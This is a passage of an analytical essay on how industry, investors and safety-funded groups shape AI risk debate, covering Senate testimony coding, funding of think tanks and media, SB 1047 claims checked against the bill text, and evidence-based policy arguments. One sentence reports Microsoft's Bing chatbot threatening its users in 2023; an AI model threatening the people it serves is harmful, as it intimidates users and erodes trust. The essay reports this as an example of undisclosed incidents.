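Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Because Booker used it first, the shared image isn't evidence that Dally's testimony persuaded him.

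The larger problem is that Leach's industry column includes several people who came to warn about AI. One is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said at his hearing that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. The column also partly includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, and the third count adds William Saunders, who left OpenAI and criticised its approach to safety. Three more industry witnesses ran companies that sell tools for making or detecting synthetic media, and those selling detection have a commercial reason to make deepfakes sound dangerous.

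Musk poses the same problem in newspaper studies. He signed the call for a pause but also owns an AI company, so his warnings count as industry speech when speakers are sorted by employer. A high industry share of voice therefore can't establish threat deflation. It might indicate the opposite in a month when executives talk mainly about extinction.

### Separating prominence from reassurance

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record each person's statements and employer separately. The records for four witnesses from the Senate hearings would look like this.

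| Witness | Employer | On the danger | On the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Raised concern, saying his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world | Proposed a federal agency to license the most capable systems |
| William Dally | Nvidia | Lowered concern, calling uncontrollable general AI science fiction | Said that AI had spread too widely to contain |
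| Christina Montgomery | IBM | Accepted that there were risks to reduce | Wanted rules for particular uses instead of the technology itself |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Raised concern | Had signed the call for a pause |

Counting the speakers by employer would give three industry voices and one academic, while counting them by what they say about danger gives two who raise concern and one who lowers it. The last column needs a separate code because a speaker can describe a grave danger and still oppose every proposed remedy.

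Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, come closer to this than the other news studies. They coded who spoke, how the speaker framed AI and whether the speaker's position was favourable or unfavourable. Their sample covered one quality newspaper and one tabloid each in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland between November 2020 and November 2022. Business people and scientists were both prominent, and journalists supplied much of the context. Most positions were favourable. The sample ends about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it covers a calmer period.

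The researchers also tested whether software could do the same job. It identified topics fairly reliably but often missed the positions of individual speakers. It also exaggerated the role of politicians and understated that of journalists because it counted names. An article can name a politician who says nothing in it. Anyone coding a large archive automatically would need to check a sample by hand.

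Even classifying statements as favourable or unfavourable is too crude for this purpose. Someone who says AI is overhyped and will never work well is criticising the companies, but also telling people not to worry about superintelligence. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026) looked for both attitudes in 208 articles from three leading American newspapers. In such a study, disappointment with AI products could look like an absence of industry influence and still leave readers less worried about future systems. A better scheme would name the risk, whether fraud, unemployment or loss of control, and record whether the statement makes it seem larger or smaller.

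It would also record the speaker's financial ties, including shares, past jobs and grants, and whether the speaker was commenting on the story or was its subject. It would note whether anyone in the article answered the claim, since a reverse marketplace failure requires the audience to go without an adequate correction. Coders should see statements with the names removed. Otherwise they may judge a remark reassuring because a lobbyist made it. Researchers should publish the coders' rate of agreement for each code, and weight articles by audience if they want to describe what the public hears. They could then say which direction each camp pushed in, but they would still have to compare the statements with the evidence before calling any of them deflation.

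### Comments to federal agencies

Anyone can comment on a rule a US federal agency proposes, and the agency must consider the comments before issuing the final version. One theory, known as information capture, is that companies gain control of this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can digest. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the theory for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each commenter cited.

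Comments from businesses contained less evidence than others of equal length, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Governments, universities and civil-society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. All types of commenter cited both unreviewed preprints and peer-reviewed articles, in nearly equal numbers overall. Many also cited themselves, and a few organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

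Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the charge of information capture, but their study is a limited measure of who gets heard. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, mostly by removing those shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, about 61% of all comments submitted, so the results describe organised commenters. A company can also have influence without citing anything, by describing its own systems or meeting officials privately.

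Agencies may not act on the evidence they receive. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. Other research they review finds that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Civil society may therefore supply more references and still have less effect on the final rules.

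### Media that investors own

None of these studies counts podcasts, newsletters or social media, where accelerationists are most active. Their best-known texts are two essays that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is software that people build and control. He accepted that AI would help criminals and hostile governments, but thought existing laws already covered most of what they might do. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* was harsher, saying that slowing AI down would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that such deaths were a form of murder. It also described "existential risk" as one of the ideas in a campaign to demoralise society.

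The manifesto also honoured a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, which had helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers hold that faster technological growth is good in itself and that attempts to restrain AI are futile or harmful. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who had started an AI hardware company. Much of e/acc consisted of jokes and slogans from unpaid supporters, so it would be wrong to treat the whole movement as an industry campaign.

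Investors own or host several of the podcasts that carry these views. Four technology investors, including David Sacks, host *All-In*. Andreessen Horowitz has its own podcasts, and in 2025 it bought the podcast network Turpentine and made the network's founder, Erik Torenberg, a partner. Mike Solana, a marketing executive at Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, started the publication *Pirate Wires*. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology companies, and said the show would keep its editorial independence.

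Unlike the tobacco industry, the owners are mostly open about these arrangements. A listener to an Andreessen Horowitz podcast knows that an investment firm made it. But the programmes rarely include anyone who would correct a mistake, since an investor interviewing the founder of a company in the firm's portfolio has little reason to ask about its failures. Ownership also doesn't determine how a programme covers risk. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so researchers would need to code TBPN's broadcasts from before and after the sale to see whether its coverage of risk changed.

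### Advertising and paid influencers

Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 the nonprofit announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. *Wired* reported in 2026 that the nonprofit was also paying social media influencers. Some promoted the benefits of AI, and others warned their followers about China's progress.

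This is the kind of paid publicity that Baum looked for in 2018 and did not find. But the warnings about China try to raise concern about one danger while arguing for fewer rules on another. A viewer who comes to think that losing a race with China is the main risk may worry less about what the winner builds. The message could be sincere, and Chinese competition is real, but it appeals to fear in the same way that accelerationists object to when safety advocates do it.

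The idea of a race was common well before this campaign. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. The dominant metaphors were a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war and a building project. Stone argues that industry speakers choose their metaphors deliberately, that advocates do not, and that the public comes to see AI as the industry does. Politicians have their own reasons to talk about national rivalry, so shared language doesn't establish who borrowed it from whom.

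Disclosure is weaker for influencers than for podcasts. Nonprofits like Build American AI don't have to name their donors publicly, so even if an influencer labels a post as an advertisement and names the group, followers won't learn from the post which investors fund the group.

### Think tanks and trade groups

Most readers understand that trade groups argue for their members. Think tanks are harder to judge because they present their work as research, and many take money from several sources. The organisations below show how much their practices vary.

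| Organisation | Where money has come from | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice, a trade association | Members including Amazon, Google and Meta | A list of members, without amounts |
| Chamber of Progress, a trade group | Corporate partners including Amazon and Google | A list of partners, without amounts |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank | Technology companies and foundations, among others | A list of supporters |
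| American Edge Project, an advocacy group | Facebook, now Meta, as its main early funder | No duty to name donors publicly |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University | A founding grant of $55 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | The names of funders, with amounts in the grant-maker's own records |
| RAND, a research institute | Mainly the US government, with more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | The names of funders, with amounts in the grant-maker's own records |

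On this limited list, the safety donors' grants are easier to trace than the companies' contributions, because Coefficient Giving publishes the size of its grants. But grant figures on a website don't help someone who comes across the think tank's work in a newspaper or a hearing. Leach's appendix lists Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre under academia and notes that she was formerly in the technology industry. It doesn't mention that the centre's founding money came from a donor who worries about catastrophic AI risk. A study that traced only corporate funding would count her as a neutral expert, and would do the same for an academic with an undisclosed grant from Google.

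Some groups are harder to trace. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in January 2026 that the political consultancy Targeted Victory had set up a nonprofit called American Resolve, which sent most of its money back to the consultancy. Targeted Victory's founder, Zac Moffatt, also helps run Leading the Future. Paying a consultancy is legal and common, but routing the money through a nonprofit makes it harder to see who is ultimately paying and for what.

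Knowing that a speaker represents a trade group doesn't tell us their position on risk, any more than knowing their employer does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety research and testing, including for catastrophic risks. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposes state AI bills on behalf of small companies. Birhane and colleagues would count this as one of their 27 mechanisms, organising small firms to oppose a policy. Small firms may well have real objections, and the relevant question is whether they would have organised without the investors' money.

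Tran and colleagues point to a study by Furnas and colleagues of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both parties' sides. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that selective use of evidence is common across policy research, and that a legislator who reads think tanks from only one side will miss most of what the other side cites.

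### Media that safety donors fund

Safety donors pay for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays fellows it places in established newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, so the report on American Resolve came from a publication with money from the opposing camp. That doesn't make the report wrong. Tarbell names its funders and says they have no say over editorial decisions.

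Industrial selection applies here as it does to company-funded scientists. A fellowship on AI will attract reporters who already think the subject is important, and its funders hope for more coverage of the risks. Even if every fellow were honest and every article accurate, newspapers would carry more stories about AI danger than they would have without the money. Editors are a safeguard because they can reject a story, but they can't publish stories on other subjects that nobody had time to write.

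Other journalism programmes have different aims. The Pulitzer Center (2025) set up its AI Accountability Network because it thought journalists caught up in hype were failing to protect the public from a powerful industry. It wants to encourage nuanced reporting, but also to "raise awareness and inspire action". A careful researcher would count it as critical of industry and keep it separate from the donors who focus on catastrophe.

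The closest equivalent to Build American AI's influencers is the Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make online videos and other content about AI risk. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has received funding from Open Philanthropy, runs a YouTube channel called *AI in Context*. The channel's film about a scenario in which AI escapes human control has drawn millions of views. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel *SciShow* about losing control of AI. The sponsorship was public, but a sponsor with a cause is paying for the trust that *SciShow*'s audience places in it as a source of science.

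Some safety advocates are also reconsidering which dangers to talk about. *From catastrophic to concrete*, published by the Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect such scenarios to their own lives. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as job losses. A group that believes AI threatens jobs can honestly say so. But if it wants rules mainly because of the risk of extinction, and leads with jobs because they work better in surveys, the audience doesn't learn its main reason for campaigning. The same objection applies to an investor who wants fewer rules and pays an influencer to talk about China.

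## Telling misleading statements from honest scepticism

Counting speakers shows who gets heard, and coding their statements shows which side each statement supports, but neither method shows whether the statements are accurate. Four steps help to check a particular statement.

1. Find the exact words in the original letter, transcript or testimony, because allies and critics both tend to sharpen a claim when they repeat it.
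2. Compare those words with the record on the day the speaker used them. Legislators may amend a bill several times, so a criticism can be right in July and wrong in September. A forecast that failed may still have been reasonable.
3. Identify what the speaker stood to gain, and whether the audience could have known about it.
4. Look for informed people who say the same thing without having that stake.

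A statement is false if the record when it was made contradicts it on any reasonable reading. It is misleading if it has a true reading but would probably leave its audience believing something the record contradicts. It is fairly contestable if informed people with nothing to gain disagree about it. The last two verdicts matter most when the record is unclear. Unlike Baum's distinction between intellectual and politicised scepticism, these verdicts don't depend on motive. A false statement isn't necessarily a lie, since proving a lie would require evidence of what the speaker knew.

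### The "black box" claim

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that researchers had solved one of the main technical problems behind worries about AI. In a letter to President Biden that November, the firm acknowledged that safety advocates often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open-source models. More than a dozen people signed the letter, including Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm used the same sentence in evidence to a House of Lords committee, and Martin Casado, one of its partners, repeated the claim at a US Senate forum.

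A language model consists of billions of numbers set automatically during training. Anyone who downloads an open model can read every number, but that doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes one of their successes. The article is from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns of human extinction. In late 2024 many models wrongly said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined a small model and found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active when it answered. In both, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. The work was impressive, but it explained a single mistake in a small model, a year after the letter to Biden.

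Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the firm's claim "massively against the scientific consensus", as Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*, an article highly critical of the firm. Nanda's employer sells closed models and competes with open ones, so he had a stake too. But researchers elsewhere agreed with him. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that people do not understand how neural networks work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, sets out what the field has yet to solve. The team includes academics at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern as well as company researchers. Nanda has since given up on fully understanding a model. He told 80,000 Hours he wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

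The most generous reading is that the firm was referring to recent progress, or to the greater access that open models give researchers. Anthropic had published a promising result in October 2023, but only for a tiny one-layer model. Neither progress nor access resolves the problem, so the claim was false when the firm made it.

The firm's stake was obvious to anyone who knew that it invests in AI companies, so disclosure was not the problem. What happened afterwards is more troubling. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", though he did not care much about the issue. Casado also conceded that it was untrue. According to Lovely's article, Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later, and If Anyone Builds It says there is no known attempt to correct the record with either government. Carmack's explanation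 points to carelessness, and there is no proof that anyone knowingly lied. But a firm that admits an error and leaves it in evidence to a legislature is responsible for continuing to mislead.

There is little sign that the claim persuaded Parliament. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* reports that the Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated, but the committee could have reached that view without the firm's help. In May 2024 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still describing an "overarching 'black box' challenge".

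The critics' own numbers need checking too. The If Anyone Builds It page says interpretability has achieved less than one-thousandth of the understanding that engineers had of the chess computer Deep Blue, but it also says that nobody calculated this figure. The ratio means "very little" and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

### What SB 1047 required

The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 produced many more disputed statements, most of which are easy to check against the bill's text. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Legislators amended it repeatedly before passing it at the end of August.

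The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. The state could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but could adjust the dollar amounts only for inflation.

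The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

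Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer had to run those tests, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to undergo yearly outside audits, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. The state attorney general could sue for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

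Large developers had already promised the White House they would do some of this testing. The bill would have made that promise a legal duty and let a court decide whether a company had taken enough care.

### What opponents said about it

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the Washington think tank Brookings published two days before the governor's decision, compared several of the opponents' claims with successive versions of the bill. The table adds the claim about federal guidance, which about eight members of Congress made in a letter to the governor.

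| Claim | Text when opponents first made it | Final text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove that a model can't possibly be used for serious harm | "Reasonable assurance", which the bill said did not mean certainty | Reasonable care | False |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | A certificate signed under penalty of perjury, a crime that requires a knowing falsehood | No perjury provision | False |
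| The bill covers fine-tuning whatever the training costs | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no stated cost | The same, and a cost above $10 million | Misleading |
| The shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI | Unclear whether it reached models outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls | Contestable at first, false of the final text |
| Developers must follow federal guidance that doesn't exist | No duty to follow it, and some guidance already existed | A duty to consider it | False |

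The jail claim came from a letter by the start-up investor Y Combinator, which warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* says more than 140 companies signed the letter. Perjury under California law requires a person to state something as true while knowing it is false, so a developer who made an honest but mistaken prediction would not have committed it.

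Andreessen Horowitz worded the same worry more carefully, warning in a published interview that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail for perjury. That is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate, but most readers would not know about this condition, so the wording is misleading. The firm's lawyers did better in a letter to Wiener that August, accepting that perjury must be wilful but arguing that officers would still be nervous about swearing to something as imprecise as the size of a future risk (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Lawyers can reasonably disagree about that. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress imagined the authorities investigating a developer for perjury after a criminal used its model to write a phishing email, again without mentioning that perjury requires a knowing lie.

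The August letter also contains a mistake about start-ups. To show how quickly the bill would spread to smaller companies, the firm wrote that at least three existing models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4) exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three models had been trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached that higher threshold, so the correct number of covered models was zero.

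The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, for which the July text set no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, which almost no start-up could afford. But computing gets cheaper, so the rule could eventually have applied to modest projects. The final bill solved this with a $10 million minimum. The firm also noted that some start-ups raise well over $100 million. A few of them might have trained a covered model, and the bill had no exemption for start-ups, so Wiener's repeated assurance that it did not apply to start-ups was also too sweeping.

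The opponents had a stronger case on open models than their critics usually admit. An open model's developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. An amendment in June limited the shutdown duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but another line still applied it to "a covered model" with no such limit. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the amendments had made the exemption "crystal clear", but that line left it unclear until the legislature added the missing words in August. Even then, as Brookings points out, a jury might have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model openly, because people can cheaply remove its safeguards. Opponents could fairly argue that the bill would discourage some open releases, but not that it would end them.

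Some of the firm's arguments are also hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In 2023 it told governments that the opacity of AI models was no longer a problem. In 2024 it complained to Wiener about "the lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety". Interpretability and safety testing are different subjects, so both statements could be true. But the firm presented the science as mature when gaps in it were a reason to regulate, then pointed to gaps when complying with regulation depended on it. This resembles the double standard for evidence in Kaufmann's list.

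### An overstatement by the bill's author

Supporters of the bill made misleading statements too. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused both investors of frightening founders and demanded a debate "rooted in fact". But he also told them that the attorney general could sue a developer only if it neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

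According to Brookings, the July version of the bill would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had happened. Legislators removed most of that power in August at Anthropic's request, and Brookings considers this the most significant of the amendments. Even the final text did not limit penalties to catastrophes. It allowed them for a violation that injured one person, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety.

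Wiener had a clear stake because he wrote the bill and needed votes for it. He may have been describing how he expected the attorney general to use the law. But he was writing to correct other people's legal errors, and a founder who relied on his letter would have badly underestimated the state's powers. The statement was false. It played down the burden of a rule, a temptation for anyone trying to get a safety law passed, but it did not exaggerate the danger from AI.

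### Who took which side, and the veto

Fortune (2024) reported that the state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to one in May, before most of the lobbying. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in August. Between the two votes, the opposition grew to include OpenAI, several Democratic members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed the bill, while LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, opposed it. More than a hundred employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported it, some against their employer's position.

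The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was among the most influential opponents of the bill. She wrote in *Fortune* that its shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI. Readers would have taken her for an independent academic, but Lovely points out that she did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her new $1 billion company. Her claim was defensible on the text available when she wrote, and she may have held the view long before the investment. Readers still needed to know about the investment, particularly because Pelosi then cited Li in her own statement against the bill. OpenAI in turn cited Pelosi, and each citation made the opposition look broader without adding a new argument.

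Some critics had no apparent stake, including the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, whom Lovely's article credits with arguing in good faith. Democrats on the House science committee made a serious argument as well as the mistaken one about guidance. They wrote that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the standards and tests needed to comply with the bill were badly underdeveloped. Many safety researchers would agree that the problem is unsolved but draw the opposite conclusion about whether to regulate.

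Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention jail, start-ups or shutdown switches. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss a small but dangerous model while imposing strict standards on a large one used for something harmless. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He accepted that there was a problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he also insisted that any state rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

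People can reasonably dispute these reasons. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, as the bill's supporters knew, but regulators can measure it before a model exists, when they cannot yet measure the actual risk. The false claims may have influenced the legislature more than the governor. Legislators removed the perjury provision and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks misrepresentation of the original standard probably contributed to the second change.

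### Claims against state laws in 2025 and 2026

After the veto, the industry went from opposing one bill to opposing state regulation in general. It mainly argued that fifty states would create an unworkable "patchwork" of rules. President Trump gave this as a reason when he signed an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws. According to The Daily Upside, almost 300 state lawmakers objected in a letter written by a South Carolina Republican.

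People can reasonably disagree about the patchwork claim. Following several different laws costs more than following one, especially for a small company without lawyers, and people with no interest in AI make the same complaint about state privacy laws. But the claim only supports replacing state laws with a national one, not removing them while Congress passes nothing. State lawmakers also have a stake, since preemption would take away some of their power.

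Supporters of preemption often added that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. This was true but misleading. Most bills never become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only about 100 measures states adopted or enacted in 2025. Many of those dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes or state agencies' use of AI, and a developer of advanced models would have had to follow very few of them.

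Andreessen Horowitz also argued that state AI laws may be unconstitutional because they burden trade between states. Its letter on SB 1047 said outright that the bill violated the Constitution, relying on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The firm was right that most of the justices accepted the legal test it wanted, but it left out that California won the case and kept its rules on pork from other states. By 2025 the firm said only that some California bills could be unconstitutional, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Courts have not settled the question, so the later claim is debatable and the earlier one was overconfident.

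### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence reflects a wider dispute about how much proof governments need before they regulate. Casado had argued in his essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

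Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a high standard of proof can keep that proof from ever being produced. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily test whether a model makes openly racist remarks, but the subtler associations that remain after they have trained those remarks away are harder to detect. A good record can also be misleading just before a disaster, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful missions.

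One comparison with earlier campaigns uses three unattributed quotations that call for more evidence before any action. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter that members of Congress wrote about SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart. The resemblance shows that the argument is old, but it doesn't reveal anyone's motives, because honest people ask for evidence in much the same words.

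The best-known case for putting evidence first is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. They argue that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. The limit to such policies is important because a mistaken ban on releasing a model can do a lot of harm and may direct money and attention to the wrong danger, while a rule that requires companies to report accidents places little burden on them and is easy to reverse. Bommasani's group did not oppose rules of the second kind, and called for incident reporting, a registry of models and more research on marginal risk. They also proposed four milestones, such as a classification of risks, but critics find these too vague to tell when they have been reached.

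Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also object that five of the 17 had company affiliations the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several members had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. The incomplete disclosure fails the third step of the procedure and was easy to avoid. It doesn't refute the argument, which the other 12 made without any such affiliation.

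The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. *Pitfalls* proposes 15 policies for producing evidence, and several resemble what Bommasani's group wanted. The groups differ mainly over what to do, while evidence is still being gathered, about a danger that might give no warning. Here the critics have the stronger argument, because a standard that requires observed harm can never justify preventing the first catastrophe. But they have not shown that any particular restriction would prevent one, and a government still has to choose between restrictions.

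Anyone who sincerely wants more evidence should support rules that would produce it. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and anyone who opposed the bill for lack of evidence could have asked to keep that requirement. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which focuses on transparency and reporting. The state Senate had approved it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

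### Sceptics without a stake

The most developed sceptical position comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products and getting those products adopted. They argue that even if inventions come quickly, adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to adapt. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, even if nobody can guarantee that a model has the right goals.

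Neither Arvind Narayanan nor Sayash Kapoor runs an AI company. They sell a book, *AI Snake Oil*, and write a newsletter, so they have some interest in being known as sceptics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book warns of extinction, has a similar interest in being known for alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can cause serious harm, and they support several kinds of transparency rule. Investors quote their doubts about superintelligence more often than their support for regulation.

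They predicted in their essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and people can now check this. In spring 2025 a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in a comparison run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* puts the lead at 0.26 points, a statistical tie. A tie does not refute the prediction, but the trend is strongly against it.

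The argument about slow adoption has held up better. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave a drug found with AI to the first patient in a final-stage trial, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. No improvement in AI would shorten the time it takes to follow patients. But safety advocates worry about what a system might do inside a laboratory or a computer network. Such delays may not apply there, so slow adoption in hospitals is poor evidence about those risks.

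Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. This is fairly contestable, but it is a good reason to distrust precise figures from either side, and equally to distrust anyone who says the probability is negligible. People who cite the argument to dismiss the danger are treating an unknown probability as a small one.

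Other independent critics consider talk of superintelligence itself to be hype. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that both people who promise a machine utopia and people who fear a machine apocalypse make AI products sound more powerful than they are. They describe language models as machines for extruding synthetic text. Hanna used to work at Google and has become one of the industry's sharpest critics, so nobody could plausibly call the book's argument industry-funded doubt.

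Whether a language model understands anything is partly a philosophical question that no test will settle. But readers who concluded that these models could not do difficult intellectual work were wrong, and critics who still call them mere text generators have to explain how they produced mathematical proofs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By December, AI had helped resolve dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics.

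In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that the leading AI models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders* reported. Reasonable people could disagree about this at the time, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had also said that the older way of improving models was running out. Andreessen had interests on both sides, because a plateau would weaken the case for regulation but also reduce the value of his firm's investments. His claim proved badly wrong over the next two years. The best models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026, and by November one of them scored 79%. Anyone who quotes the 2024 remark today as evidence that AI has stalled is making a false statement, although Andreessen was not making one when he said it.

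## Testing the charge that safety concerns are regulatory capture

Some opponents of AI regulation say leading AI companies warn of catastrophe to obtain laws that protect them from competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. If the charge is true, these companies are spending money to exaggerate the risks of AI, rather than to reassure the public as tobacco companies did about smoking.

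### Stigler, Yandle and the cost of a rule

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He was challenging the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Firms want subsidies, limits on new competitors and help in keeping prices up, which a competitive market won't give them, and an industry can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since 1938. He acknowledged that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurts the industry concerned.

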